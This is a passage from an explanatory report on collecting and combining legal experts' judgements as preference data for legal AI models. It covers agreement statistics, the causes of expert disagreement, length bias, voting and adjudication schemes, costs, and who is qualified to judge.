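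The first two experts agreed on 66.6% of the pairs. One said yes to 50% and the other to 67%, so they would agree on 50% by chance (0.50 × 0.67 + 0.50 × 0.33), which gives a kappa of 0.33. As in AIReg-Bench, one expert was stricter, saying no in 256 of the 339 disputes. The third expert, who settled the disputes, said no in 314 of them.

Many disputes were about whether a passage stated facts or applied the law. Article 1219 lets a party refuse to perform a contract if the other side's failure to perform is serious enough. In one case, the court wrote that a company had not shown that it was permanently without electricity, so a total refusal to perform was not justified. One expert labelled the passage "no", probably because it reads like a finding of fact. Another thought the court was applying the test of seriousness, and the third expert agreed. In 43% of the disputes, the third expert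 decided that the passage only described facts or a party's claims. Floro and colleagues compare such passages to Hart's penumbra but acknowledge that they have not shown the law itself to be ambiguous.

Their main claim is that models fail on the disputed cases. Their best system, which combined four models, wrongly reported a citation in 66 passages, 45 of which were disputed. Disputed passages make up a third of the benchmark but two thirds of these false alarms. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because a false alarm is possible only where the final label is no, and the third expert settled most disputes as no. Disputed passages make up 314 of the 565 with that label, so if the false alarms were spread evenly, about 37 of the 66 would still be on disputed passages.

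The fairer comparison is between false alarm rates, which were 14.3% on disputed passages and 8.4% on the others. This modest difference was statistically significant for seven of the nine individual classifiers the researchers tested, but they found no significant difference for missed citations.

It is also unclear how many of the 45 false alarms are mistakes, because in every disputed pair one of the two main experts, both trained in French law, had said yes. The system was no less confident about disputed passages than about undisputed ones, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about twice as large for the disputed passages (0.30 against 0.15). A developer therefore could not rely on the system's confidence to identify cases where experts would disagree.

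The 66.6% figure is weak evidence about French lawyers in general, because the researchers deliberately made the benchmark hard. They kept only pairs in which OpenAI's o3 model had detected a citation, so every pair was at least plausible. As a check, the same two experts labelled 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, and they agreed on 98.

### When nearly every answer gets the same label

In that check, one expert said no to all 100 pairs and the other said no to 98, so they agreed on 98% of the pairs. The agreement expected by chance is also 98% (1.00 × 0.98 + 0.00 × 0.02), so kappa is zero despite the high agreement.

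Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, and Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) avoided it in *LP-Eval* by measuring agreement with a statistic called Gwet's AC1. They had language models state the legal rules in 50 paragraphs from decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A final-year law student and a research assistant with a doctorate in law then rated 100 of these statements. The raters found all but five valid and gave most statements the top score of 3 on each measure of quality. The paper gives their agreement as 0.96 in one place and 0.94 in another.

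AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, it is

$$\mathrm{AC1}=\frac{p_o-p_c}{1-p_c},\qquad p_c=2q(1-q)$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and q is the share of all verdicts, from both judges together, that are "yes". Kappa assumes that a judge who says no 98% of the time would do the same when guessing. Under AC1, chance agreement is 50% when the two labels are equally common and approaches zero when nearly every verdict is the same.

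The next table gives both statistics for the French pairs and for the two lenient lawyers in the earlier explanation of kappa, who each accepted 90 of 100 answers and agreed on 80.

| Verdicts | Raw agreement | Chance agreement for kappa | Kappa | Chance agreement for AC1 | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,015 difficult French pairs | 66.6% | 50% | 0.33 | 49% | 0.35 |
| 100 French pairs that o3 rejected | 98% | 98% | 0.00 | 2% | 0.98 |
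| Two lenient lawyers, 100 answers | 80% | 82% | −0.11 | 18% | 0.76 |

Kappa and AC1 are close when both labels are common and differ when one is rare. Neither is better in every case. AC1 is more sensible for the pairs that o3 rejected, since most of them were plainly not citations. The lenient lawyers never rejected the same answer, so a developer who wants them to catch bad answers should pay more attention to their kappa of −0.11 than to their AC1 of 0.76.

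The same caution applies to LP-Eval's score of 0.96. It shows that the two annotators rarely contradicted each other, but it is weak evidence that they could identify the same flawed statements. Two of the three language models that Xu and colleagues tried as judges gave every statement full marks. Such a judge does not show which statements are worse, yet its AC1 with an expert who gave full marks to 95 of 100 statements would be about 0.95. All five invalid statements failed because they did not express a legal norm, and the researchers report that this criterion was a significant source of disagreement.

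Reporting agreement on the rare label separately would help with preference data. For the lenient lawyers, that agreement is zero, which is easier to interpret than either statistic.

### Reviewers who all miss the same issues

Perfect agreement does not guarantee quality either. Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) worked at Onit, a company that sells legal software. For *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, they had senior lawyers, junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers check ten procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand against a list of standards. They used the senior lawyers' majority verdict as the reference answer. Agreement, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.72 among the senior lawyers, 0.77 among the juniors, 1.0 among the outsourced reviewers and 0.92 across all three groups combined.

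Despite the name, Cronbach's alpha is a different statistic from Krippendorff's. Psychologists mostly use it to check whether the items in a questionnaire measure the same thing. Applied to reviewers, it is

$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_T^2}\right)$$

where k is the number of reviewers, s_i² is the variance of one reviewer's verdicts and s_T² is the variance of the reviewers' combined total on each point. If the reviewers tend to raise the same issues, the total varies much more than their separate verdicts would lead one to expect, and alpha approaches 1.

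Cronbach's alpha therefore measures whether verdicts rise and fall together, not whether they are the same. If one expert always scored one point below another on a five-point scale, their alpha would be 1. Alpha also increases with the number of reviewers. If the correlation between any two reviewers is 0.4 and each reviewer's verdicts vary by the same amount, alpha is 0.57 for two reviewers, 0.77 for five and 0.87 for ten. This may be why the combined figure of 0.92 is higher than the separate figures for senior and junior lawyers. Martin and colleagues suggest that junior lawyers agreed more than senior ones because their training was more consistent, but the difference of 0.05 could also come from the sizes of the two groups.

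For yes-or-no verdicts, an alpha of exactly 1 means that all the outsourced reviewers gave the same verdict on every point. They may have used a shared checklist or conferred. They identified 82% of the issues that the senior majority had identified, so they all missed the same 18%. The junior lawyers agreed with one another less. They found slightly more of the issues (85%) but also raised more false ones.

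If these reviewers labelled preference pairs, their data would look ideal. A reward model could learn to predict the labels very accurately, but it would also learn the omissions.

The senior lawyers' disagreement also affects the main result, that the best model performed as well as the human reviewers. On a combined measure of issues found and false alarms avoided, the outsourced reviewers scored 0.874, a long-outdated version of GPT-4 scored 0.871 and the junior lawyers scored 0.860. But where the senior lawyers were split, a reviewer who sided with the minority lost points. With ten contracts and a disputed reference answer, these differences are too small to rank the model and the two groups of reviewers.

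### What experts disagree about

An agreement score does not show why two experts disagree, and few researchers have looked into the reasons. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (Ravichander, Black and colleagues, 2019) is an early exception. It presents PrivacyQA, a dataset of 1,750 questions that members of the public asked about mobile apps. Seven experts with legal training marked the sentences in each app's privacy policy that answered the questions. The researchers then examined 100 questions that at least three experts had answered and found disagreement on 26.

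In 11 of the 26 disagreements, the experts understood the question differently. For example, a user who asks "who can contact me through the app" may want to know about the app's features, the company's use of personal data or other companies' use of it. In four, the experts relied on different passages, and in three they interpreted the policy differently. In two, some experts accepted a partial answer and others did not. The last six had other causes, including personal views about whether standard wording counts as evidence.

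The true rate of disagreement is probably higher than 26%. Ravichander and colleagues counted a disagreement only if more than one expert departed from the majority and the passages did not overlap at all. They had also removed answers to questions that a minority of the experts had declined to answer.

Specialists also had trouble with unclear questions. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) gave two experts in international human rights law the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant had invoked, the experts predicted whether the court would find a violation and highlighted the words in the facts that supported their prediction. Across 76 combinations of case and article, the experts' agreement on which words to highlight had an average kappa of 0.24 and a maximum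 of 0.56.

Comparing highlights word by word is a strict test of agreement, because two lawyers who rely on the same event may mark different sentences about it. One expert also highlighted more text than the other, averaging 485 words compared with 373. The low kappa therefore does not show that the experts disagreed about the law in most cases.

The researchers found that the experts agreed significantly less on secondary claims that the court's public database leaves out, and on Article 6, the right to a fair trial, which has many separate parts. The average kappa was only 0.09 in one of these groups and 0.15 in the other. The experts said they needed to know which part of an article the applicant relied on and which claim was the main one. They also agreed less when the description of the facts was longer.

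The experts agreed more on cases that had divided the court's own judges, although Xu and colleagues had expected legal difficulty to reduce agreement. The researchers suggest that the law on those points had settled by the time the experts read the cases. They also report that the experts' highlights matched better when the experts predicted different outcomes, but the paper is inconsistent about how this variable was coded, so the result may be the reverse.

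### Which disagreements can better instructions remove?

These studies suggest six causes of disagreement. The table illustrates them with a tenant who asks whether a lease clause against "pets" covers a guide dog.

| Cause | How two experts might differ | What better instructions can do |
|---|---|---|
| Misread question | One explains whether the clause applies, the other whether the landlord can evict | Remove most of it, by stating what the tenant wants to know |
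| Different facts assumed | One assumes a trained guide dog, the other a puppy still in training | Remove most of it, by supplying the facts or forbidding assumptions |
| Different sources | One reads only the lease, the other also applies discrimination law | Reduce it, by naming the jurisdiction, the date and the permitted sources |
| Different interpretive method | One relies on the usual sense of "pet", the other on the purpose of the clause | Hide it, by prescribing one method |
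| Different standard of quality | One prefers a short answer, the other a full set of authorities | Reduce it, by using a rubric with weights |
| Plain error | One overlooks an exception in the next clause | Very little, since the expert already had the right instructions |

In PrivacyQA, clearer questions and rules about evidence might have prevented 17 of the 26 disagreements: the 11 about what the user meant, the four about which passages to rely on and the two about partial answers. The three about what the policy meant would probably have remained, along with some of the other six. In the human rights study, the researchers could have told the experts which part of Article 6 each applicant relied on.

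These are worthwhile gains for training, because a reward model would otherwise treat a misread question as a division of legal opinion.

Instructions can also specify the standard of quality, as they did for the Korean lawyers in the LEGIT study, who agreed closely. The students in LAiW had only general criteria, such as completeness and accuracy, and no guidance on how to weigh them against each other.

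Disagreements over sources are harder to remove when finding the right source is part of the legal problem. In another of the French disputes, a court held that a copy of a loan offer was only a "beginning of proof in writing", a concept in Article 1361 of the Civil Code. One expert concluded that the court had applied this article. Another disagreed because consumer credit comes under the Consumer Code, which has its own rules of proof. An instruction saying which code governs consumer credit would have settled the disagreement by giving the experts the answer they were supposed to find.

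Prescribing an interpretive method has a similar drawback. If Floro and colleagues had told their experts to answer no whenever in doubt, the more lenient expert would probably have moved closer to the stricter one, raising kappa, but the boundary between fact and law would have been no clearer. The European Convention is also abstract by design, so that courts can adapt it to many situations, and telling experts to read it in only one way would hide the other readings open to a court.

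Writing good instructions takes several attempts. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, wanted a legal expert to judge whether highlighted passages supported a finding of the European Court of Human Rights. Four legal experts labelled three decisions separately, discussed their differences and revised the guidelines. They repeated this in three more rounds, with four, two and three decisions, partly to settle what it means for a passage to "support" a conclusion. Pilot work does not guarantee agreement, however. The two specialists in the 2023 study refined their guidelines on ten pilot cases, but their average kappa was still only 0.24.

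Even when a legal task is clear, the reference answers can be wrong, so an expert who disagrees with them may be right. Namazov and colleagues checked a 2019 dataset that other researchers had used to train models on the same court's decisions. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled as having no violation of human rights, the court had reached that conclusion in only 652. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the court never decided whether there had been a violation.

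A question is contested only if competent experts still disagree after considering the same sources, so their first verdicts cannot establish that it is contested. The expert who gave the credit-scoring system a 1 may have read Article 9 more strictly than the other two, or may have missed a paragraph. The experts in AIReg-Bench justified every score in writing, so a reader can look for the reason, which would not be possible with only a preference pair.

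## How should expert judgements be collected and combined?

Even with good instructions, a developer has to choose how to ask legal experts for their judgements and how to turn conflicting ones into training data.

### Choosing the questions

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 tasks from a private collection that former lawyers at large American firms wrote for Harvey, a legal software company. The tasks include analysing a deposition and redrafting an indemnity clause, but none covers family, immigration or criminal law. A model trained on judgements of this work would learn little about answering a tenant's legal questions.

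The 51 practising lawyers who judged the documents could skip tasks outside their expertise. They skipped a memorandum on employee share awards in a merger 19% of the time. Skipping keeps guesses out of the data, and developers can also use a high skip rate to identify questions that need a specialist.

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, sixteen US law professors wrote 40 questions typical of contracts courses and then judged answers to them. Judges who write the questions know what the questions mean, but they may leave out problems they find dull or cannot solve.

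The developer must also decide what to ask about each pair of answers. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) points out that one vote can combine what a person wants with a prediction about how to achieve it. Someone rating advice for a person in a health crisis may want that person to survive, yet be wrong about which advice would help. For a mental health chatbot, the researchers had members of the public set the goals and seven experts write rules for reaching them. A legal developer could likewise ask a tenant whether she wants to stay in the flat or leave without paying, and ask a lawyer which answer would help her do that.

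### A choice, a score or a rubric?

Yang and colleagues tested forced choices against rubrics. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate versions of documents. Each lawyer alternated between comparing the documents in pairs on one task and scoring them on the next with a rubric that other legal experts had written.

The lawyers chose the document from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. Rubric scores put the documents in the intended order 54.2% of the time, where 50% is chance. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score.

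After pooling the verdicts on each task, the rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for choices and 0.15 for rubrics. Pooling makes the choices look more accurate than any one lawyer was. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 judgements per task, and 17 independent judges who are each right 66.9% of the time will reach a correct majority about 93% of the time. Pooling helped the rubrics much less, because adding scores only gives a more precise estimate of whatever the rubric measures. The two documents earned the same points in about three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria.

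The lawyers chose quickly, which is a reason for caution. Judging by the reported differences in length, the three documents for a task probably totalled more than 4,000 words, which would take over a quarter of an hour to read. At the median pace, the lawyers made three comparisons in about six minutes, so many of them must have skimmed.

In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) prefers rubrics for exams because a choice between answers alone gives no reasons that anyone could check. But rubrics are slow to write. Nagl reports that each item in PLawBench, a Chinese benchmark of practical legal tasks, took about three hours of expert time, including its rubric.

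In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), evaluators compared two medical answers on five dimensions, using a five-point preference scale for each. A lawyer could use such a scale to mark one answer as slightly better on completeness and much worse on accuracy. A single choice between the answers would not record these differences.

### Reference answers, research and time

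A reference answer helps a judge notice a missed exception, but it does not by itself make judges agree. Nagl describes 15 scripts from a German mock law exam, each graded by 15 or 16 markers who had the model solution. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.5 points apart on average. In another German mock exam, the spread was 5.25 points among markers without a point scheme and 2.94 among those with one.

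German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, even if it reaches a different result from the model solution. To limit the influence of a reference answer, a developer could record the judge's choice first, then show the reference and allow a change. The data should include both verdicts, because a change suggests that the judge had either overlooked something or deferred to the reference.

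If judges aren't allowed to look anything up, their labels depend partly on what they remember. Marino and colleagues let their annotators consult websites and existing literature. Research makes labels more accurate but slower to produce. If judges use a language model for their research, its mistakes can enter labels the developer believes are human, and the model may be biased towards an answer it wrote itself.

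A minimum rating time helps catch careless work. The clinical researchers discarded ratings that took under ten seconds, but a lawyer can spend a minute on two long answers without reading either. A sensible minimum for legal work would depend on how many words the lawyer has to read.

### Hiding the author and separating quality from length

Judges should not know whether a professor, a junior lawyer or a model wrote an answer. The clinical researchers hid the vendors' names, formatted both answers identically and randomly assigned them to positions A and B. Lawyers may still recognise a model's phrasing, so it is worth asking them afterwards to guess who wrote each answer, because accurate guesses would mean the blinding had failed.

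Length is harder to hide, and in *JudgmentBench* the document from the higher quality level was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons with the weaker document replaced by a version longer than the excellent one. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,100, the target for the replacement was 1,900, so that the weaker document was now longer by the same 400 words. The excellent documents won 70.3% of these comparisons before the change and 43.7% after it.

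To separate the two influences, the researchers assumed that length helped the excellent document before the change as much as it hurt it afterwards:

$$p_{\text{before}}=50+Q+L,\qquad p_{\text{after}}=50+Q-L$$

Here p is the percentage of wins, L is the part of the advantage associated with length, and Q is the rest. Subtracting the equations gives L = (70.3 − 43.7)/2 = 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. About two thirds of the original advantage was therefore associated with length.

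With length balanced, the excellent documents would win 57.0% of the time. That is little better than the 54.2% for rubrics, though the figures come from different sets of comparisons and rubric scores may also depend on length. The evidence that lawyers judge quality better by choosing than by scoring is therefore much weaker than the correlations of 0.91 and 0.15 suggest. Not all of L is bias, since a longer memorandum may cover a risk that the shorter one omits. Rewriting a document to reach a word count can also change its substance.

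For training data, the simplest precaution is to request answers of similar length rather than cut them afterwards, which may remove a qualification that made an answer correct. A developer can also include pairs in which the shorter answer is better, so that the reward model does not learn to prefer answers just because they are longer.

### Training, calibration and reasons

Marino and colleagues gave their annotators a training session on the AI Act, and a co-author with a law degree checked the labels, but the gap between the strict and the lenient annotator remained. A developer could adjust each judge's scores by their usual distance from the panel, but this works only if the judges have scored comparable material, and the strict judge might be the one who is right.

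According to Nagl, examination boards have markers grade the same scripts before the real marking starts, and later slip in scripts with known scores to catch markers who have become stricter or more lenient. Researchers collecting preference data could similarly insert pairs in which one answer contains a planted error.

Judges also need to agree on how heavily to penalise different errors. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from Swiss law exams, used language models to grade answers against professors' solutions. Two co-authors with doctoral-level legal training first ran a pilot and found that setting the penalties was a key difficulty. A human panel faces the same decision when it compares an answer that invents a citation with one that omits an issue.

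If judges give a sentence or two of reasons with each verdict, the developer can tell a disagreement about law from a misread question. German examiners must give candidates the essential reasons for a grade but need not address every point, and a similar rule would keep the cost of labelling down. Judges who use a rubric should be able to mark a criterion as uncertain or not applicable, as well as unmet. Otherwise an answer may lose points for skipping a step that its sound reasoning made unnecessary.

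### What a majority vote adds

The usual way to combine verdicts is by majority vote. Suppose three judges each choose correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five judges, this rises to 94.2%.

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out this result in 1785. It holds only if the judges' mistakes are independent and each judge is right more than half the time. The table shows how often the majority is right when one of these conditions fails.

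| Assumption | One judge | Three | Five | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | Nearly 100% |
| Each is right 80% of the time, and half the errors are common to all | 80% | 86.9% | 89.0% | 90% |
| Each is right 40% of the time, with independent errors | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | Nearly 0% |

In the second row, all the judges make the same mistake on 10% of questions, perhaps because they trained before a reform. On the other questions, each errs independently one time in nine. The majority's accuracy never exceeds 90%, however many judges the developer adds. A larger panel would not have helped the outsourced contract reviewers who all missed the same 18% of issues.

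The third row describes a question that most lawyers get wrong, for example because they overlook an exception. A larger panel is then more likely to give the wrong label. Replacing a fifth generalist with a specialist in the field may help more than adding ten generalists.

The calculation does not apply when a question has no single right answer. Suppose 60% of competent lawyers would prefer answer A and 40% would prefer B. A random panel of three would choose A 64.8% of the time, and a panel of five 68.3%. The larger panel chooses the more popular answer more often, but that answer is no more correct. Three lawyers chosen at random would also be unanimous 28% of the time, so a unanimous panel does not prove that the question is settled.

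For scores, developers usually take an average. If R is the reliability of one judge's scores, meaning how closely they track those of other judges, the average of k judges has reliability

$$R_k=\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.81 for three professors' combined grades and 0.96 for all 17, which matches the study's own figure. Combining three professors' grades therefore removes more than half of the unreliability.

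The lowest score from a group of judges is sometimes more useful than the average. Fan and colleagues used the lowest score from their model judges to suppress over-generous grades. Suppose three human judges make mistakes independently. If each misses a serious error 20% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if each also objects to 10% of sound answers, at least one will object to 27.1% of them. The lowest score is therefore better for screening out dangerous advice than for choosing between two competent answers.

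### Adjudication and discussion

One way to reduce the number of judgements is to start with two judges and call a third only when they disagree. If the judges are independent and each is right 80% of the time, the first two agree on the right answer in 64% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 4%, and disagree in 32%. The third judge decides 80% of those disagreements correctly, so the final label is right in 64 + 25.6 = 89.6% of cases. This is the same accuracy as a majority of three, but each question needs 2.32 judgements on average instead of three.

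An adjudicator who is right 90% of the time raises accuracy to 92.8%. The remaining errors include the 4% of cases where the first two experts agree on the wrong answer, which never reach the adjudicator. Adjudication also lets one person's habits decide every close question. In the French study, the third expert settled nearly all the disputes as "no".

Adjudicators who see the earlier verdicts may follow one of them. Nagl reports that markers drift towards a grade they have already seen. An adjudicator could decide without seeing the verdicts, then read both sets of reasons and confirm or change that decision.

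Discussion is useful for correcting mistakes that a colleague can point out, such as an overlooked definition. It is risky on contested questions, where a junior lawyer may defer to a partner and create a false record of consensus. Collecting separate votes before and after the discussion helps distinguish correction from deference. If four judges adopt the fifth judge's view after reading a clause she found, the new label is probably better, but if they change their votes without citing anything new, the first votes are more informative.

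### Keeping the votes and choosing whose count

A developer can also store all the votes, for instance as 3–2, and decide later how to use them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) argues that this is not enough, because the proportions show how many people disagree but not who they are or why they disagree. It says developers should state openly whose labels a model should follow.

The researchers used data from 17,280 people who had rated how toxic social media comments were. They trained a model to predict how each person would rate a new comment from that person's earlier ratings and details such as age and political affiliation. A developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The program repeatedly draws twelve people who match that makeup, averages their predicted ratings, and returns the median result of all the juries. It can also find the smallest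 change to the jury's makeup that would reverse the decision.

In a 2022 study of comment toxicity, 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, and the results differed from those of an ordinary model on 14% of comments. The study did not test legal answers, but an example about leases shows how the method would work for them. Suppose 70% of landlords' lawyers and 20% of tenants' lawyers prefer answer A to answer B on a question about repairs. A jury of nine landlords' lawyers and three tenants' lawyers would give A an expected 57.5% of the votes. With six of each, A's expected share would fall to 45% and it would lose, even though the lawyers' preferences are the same.

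An ordinary majority vote makes the same choice implicitly, because the jury is whoever signed up. Jury learning makes the choice explicit, but developers still have to justify it. It also needs far more data than most legal projects have. Each person in the toxicity data had rated at least 20 comments, and there were enough people to fill many different juries. If the data included only four tenants' lawyers, the model would learn the habits of those four. A developer with a small panel would do better to recruit the intended mix of lawyers and count their actual votes.

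To protect minorities, Konya and colleagues used another rule, which looked for goals with the highest support in whichever group supported them least. Under that rule, A scores 20% in the lease example and B scores 30%, so B wins. But neither would have met the researchers' requirement of more than 66% support across groups, so it would be sensible to record that the two kinds of lawyer disagree about this pair.

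### Price, supply and permission

Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from two large firms at $1,000 an hour, and that of lawyers recruited through Snorkel AI, a data company, at $125. These are estimates of what the time was worth, not wages, and many of the lawyers worked pro bono. The estimated total was about $48,500 for 242 hours. At those rates, the firms' lawyers must have supplied only about 21 of the hours, but they account for over 40% of the estimated value.

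Money cannot always solve a shortage of legal experts. Marino and colleagues found very few experts on the AI Act who were willing and able to do long annotation work, so they accepted people with more general legal training. Smaller jurisdictions and languages probably have the same problem. Translating questions could reach more lawyers, but it can also change their legal meaning, which is why Fan and colleagues kept their German and English exam questions in the original language.

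Confidentiality limits which documents experts can judge, as well as who can judge them. Marino and colleagues used invented compliance documents partly because companies publish almost no real ones. Lawyers also cannot show a client's contract to an outside panel without permission. Removing names may not be enough. Nagl points out that exam scripts are personal data under EU law, that sending them to a model provider requires a legal basis and a data processing contract, and that replacing names with codes does not remove these duties.

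If a developer uses a commercial model to write the answers, they should check before paying lawyers to judge them whether the provider's terms allow customers to train a competing model on that output.

### An illustrative protocol for 200 questions

The following plan is illustrative and untested, and its times are assumed. A developer wants preference pairs for 200 questions about interpreting commercial contracts in one jurisdiction. Two lawyers prepare invented contracts with the relevant facts, the date and the governing law. They include clauses with a settled meaning as well as clauses that courts could read either way. Each question gets two answers of similar length and identical layout, neither longer than 500 words.

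Twelve practising contract lawyers, six who usually act for suppliers and six who usually act for customers, attend a three-hour session and discuss ten practice pairs of answers. Three of the lawyers then judge each real pair, working separately, in random order and without knowing who wrote the answers. They may use legal databases but not language models. Each lawyer chooses the better answer, rates how strongly they prefer it, flags any legal error in either answer and explains the choice in two sentences.

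If the three lawyers are not unanimous, two more judge the same pair of answers. If the vote is then 3–2, all five discuss the pair for fifteen minutes and vote again. The developer keeps a record of every vote and of which side each lawyer usually represents. Each lawyer also receives five pairs that each contain a planted error.

| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing questions and answers | 200 questions at 30 minutes | 100 |
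| Training | 12 lawyers for 3 hours | 36 |
| First judgements | 600 at 15 minutes | 150 |
| Extra judgements | 2 each for 100 split pairs, at 15 minutes | 50 |
| Planted errors | 60 judgements at 15 minutes | 15 |
| Discussion | 50 pairs, 5 lawyers, 15 minutes | 62.5 |
| Total | | 413.5 |

At $125 an hour, the lawyers' time would cost about $51,700, or $258 per question, excluding recruitment and software. At $1,000 an hour, it would cost $413,500. The estimate depends most on the assumption that each judgement takes fifteen minutes. If each took 25 minutes, roughly the pace of the law students who verified pairs for Huang and colleagues, the total would rise to about 557 hours and $69,600 at the lower rate.

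## Who is qualified to judge: professors, practitioners, courts or clients?

The plan for 200 contract questions relies on twelve practising lawyers. A developer could instead ask contracts professors, follow court rulings, or ask the businesses whose contracts are in dispute. To choose between them, the developer has to decide what makes someone an adequate judge of a legal answer.

### Four grounds for counting someone as a judge

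Suppose a bakery and a flour mill have had a supply contract for nine years, and the mill gives 30 days' notice that it will stop deliveries. The bakery's owner asks a legal model what she can do. Answer A is that the mill probably owes her several months' notice, with an explanation of how to claim damages. Answer B is to look for another supplier today and offer the mill a higher price for a short extension.

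One reason to trust someone to judge a legal answer is that they know the law in question. Someone who knows how local courts have measured reasonable notice can tell whether "several months" is right. A tax lawyer, or a contract lawyer from another country, might have to look it up.

Another qualification is the authority to decide. If the owner sues, the court's ruling on the notice period binds both sides, even if a professor disagrees with it. This authority belongs to the office, so a retired judge who labels preference pairs for a developer still has her knowledge but can no longer settle a dispute. Courts do not compare chatbot answers, so their rulings affect the training data only when developers use them as reference answers. The owner has a smaller authority, because only she can decide whether to sue.

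The owner also has a stake in the result, which gives her a claim to be heard even if she knows no law. She knows that she has enough flour for two weeks and cannot afford a long lawsuit, and she has good reason to read both answers carefully.

The remaining qualification is independence. A lawyer who hopes to run the lawsuit has a reason to prefer answer A, and whoever wrote answer B has a reason to prefer it. Expectations can also bias a judge who has nothing to gain. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated versions of an acknowledgement of debt. They consistently rated documents labelled as human work more correct than those labelled as AI work, although correctness was among the most objective qualities they assessed.

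| Judge | Knowledge of the law | Authority to decide | Stake | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts professor | Strong on doctrine, often weaker on local practice and costs | None over the dispute | Very small | Usually, unless she wrote one of the answers |
| Practising contract lawyer | Strong on doctrine and practice in her own jurisdiction | None over the dispute | Fees and liability, if she acts for the client | Partial, since one course of action may pay her more |
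| Court | Strong on the points the parties argue | Full, subject to appeal | None | Strong, because a judge with an interest must stand aside |
| Client | Usually weak, but she knows the facts and her aims | Only over what she does herself | The largest | None |

Nobody in the table meets all four grounds, and nobody could, because a person with a great deal to lose is not independent of the result. Recruiting more judges of the same kind does not help, because even fifty professors would not owe the rent if the bakery closed.

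### Sixteen professors judge their colleagues and two models

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* tests professors as judges in detail. The researchers invited all 60 professors who had taught first-year contracts from a particular casebook in the previous four years, and 16, from 14 US law schools, took part. Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class. The researchers chose 40 of these, 10 each on particular cases or statutes, doctrines, hypothetical disputes and policy. One hypothetical question is whether the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz can insist on a promised $10,000 prize if the person who offered it shouts "I REVOKE!" through a bullhorn when the swimmers are about halfway.

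Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. The researchers asked them to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research where possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The researchers told both systems to write between 50 and 108 words per answer, ideally about 90, to match the typical length of the professors' sample answers.

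In the final stage, in August 2025, the professors saw two anonymous answers at a time and chose the one they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie, and they never judged their own answers. They could also flag either answer as harmful to student learning. They made 2,918 choices. Every pair included at least one answer from a model, so the professors never compared two colleagues' answers.

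| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | NotebookLM | Professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won, model against professor | 75.92% | 74.75% | 24.67% |
| Rate of harm flags | 3.41% | 3.64% | 12.06% |

On average, the two models won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors, and evaluators flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful. Each of the sixteen professors chose the models' answers over their colleagues' at least 56% of the time. The models' advantage was similar for all four kinds of question.

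The professors' results varied widely, which the averages don't show. One professor won 51% of comparisons with the models, while another won 3%. The share of answers flagged as harmful ranged from 1% for one professor, lower than for either model, to almost 40% for another. The models therefore did much better than a typical professor writing quickly, and about as well as the best one.

The models might have won because their answers impressed weaker professors who could not recognise a good one. To test this, the researchers used each professor's own win rate as a measure of skill. They found no significant evidence that more skilled professors judged the models differently, though sixteen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

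### How much of the preference was style?

The models could have won on presentation. To test this, the researchers measured seven surface features of each answer: length, readability, organisation, nuance, confidence of tone, references to legal authority, and teaching devices such as questions to the reader. They then predicted the professors' choices from these features alone. In essence, the prediction was

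$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k b_k\,\big[f_k(A)-f_k(B)\big]\Big)$$

where f_k(A) is the standardised value of feature k for answer A, and b_k is the estimated influence of that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score made up entirely of style.

Length influenced the professors' choices most. With the other features equal, they would pick an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival (on a logarithmic scale) about 65% of the time. They would pick an answer one standard deviation easier to read only 43% of the time, and one with more teaching devices 41% of the time. The other four features had no detectable effect. The professors tended to pick longer and denser answers for first-year students, who might have chosen differently.

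The models won more often than these features predicted, and the gap was widest where the features made a win least likely. The researchers conclude that content probably accounts for part of the preference, but warn that their estimates do not establish causation. The split between style and content is also uncertain in both directions. Longer answers may have won because they mentioned another relevant rule, in which case some of the effect of length is due to content. Counting words and question marks also misses much of what makes prose read well, so some of the unexplained advantage may still come from style, including awkward sentences that professors might have fixed with more time.

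### Did the professors share a standard?

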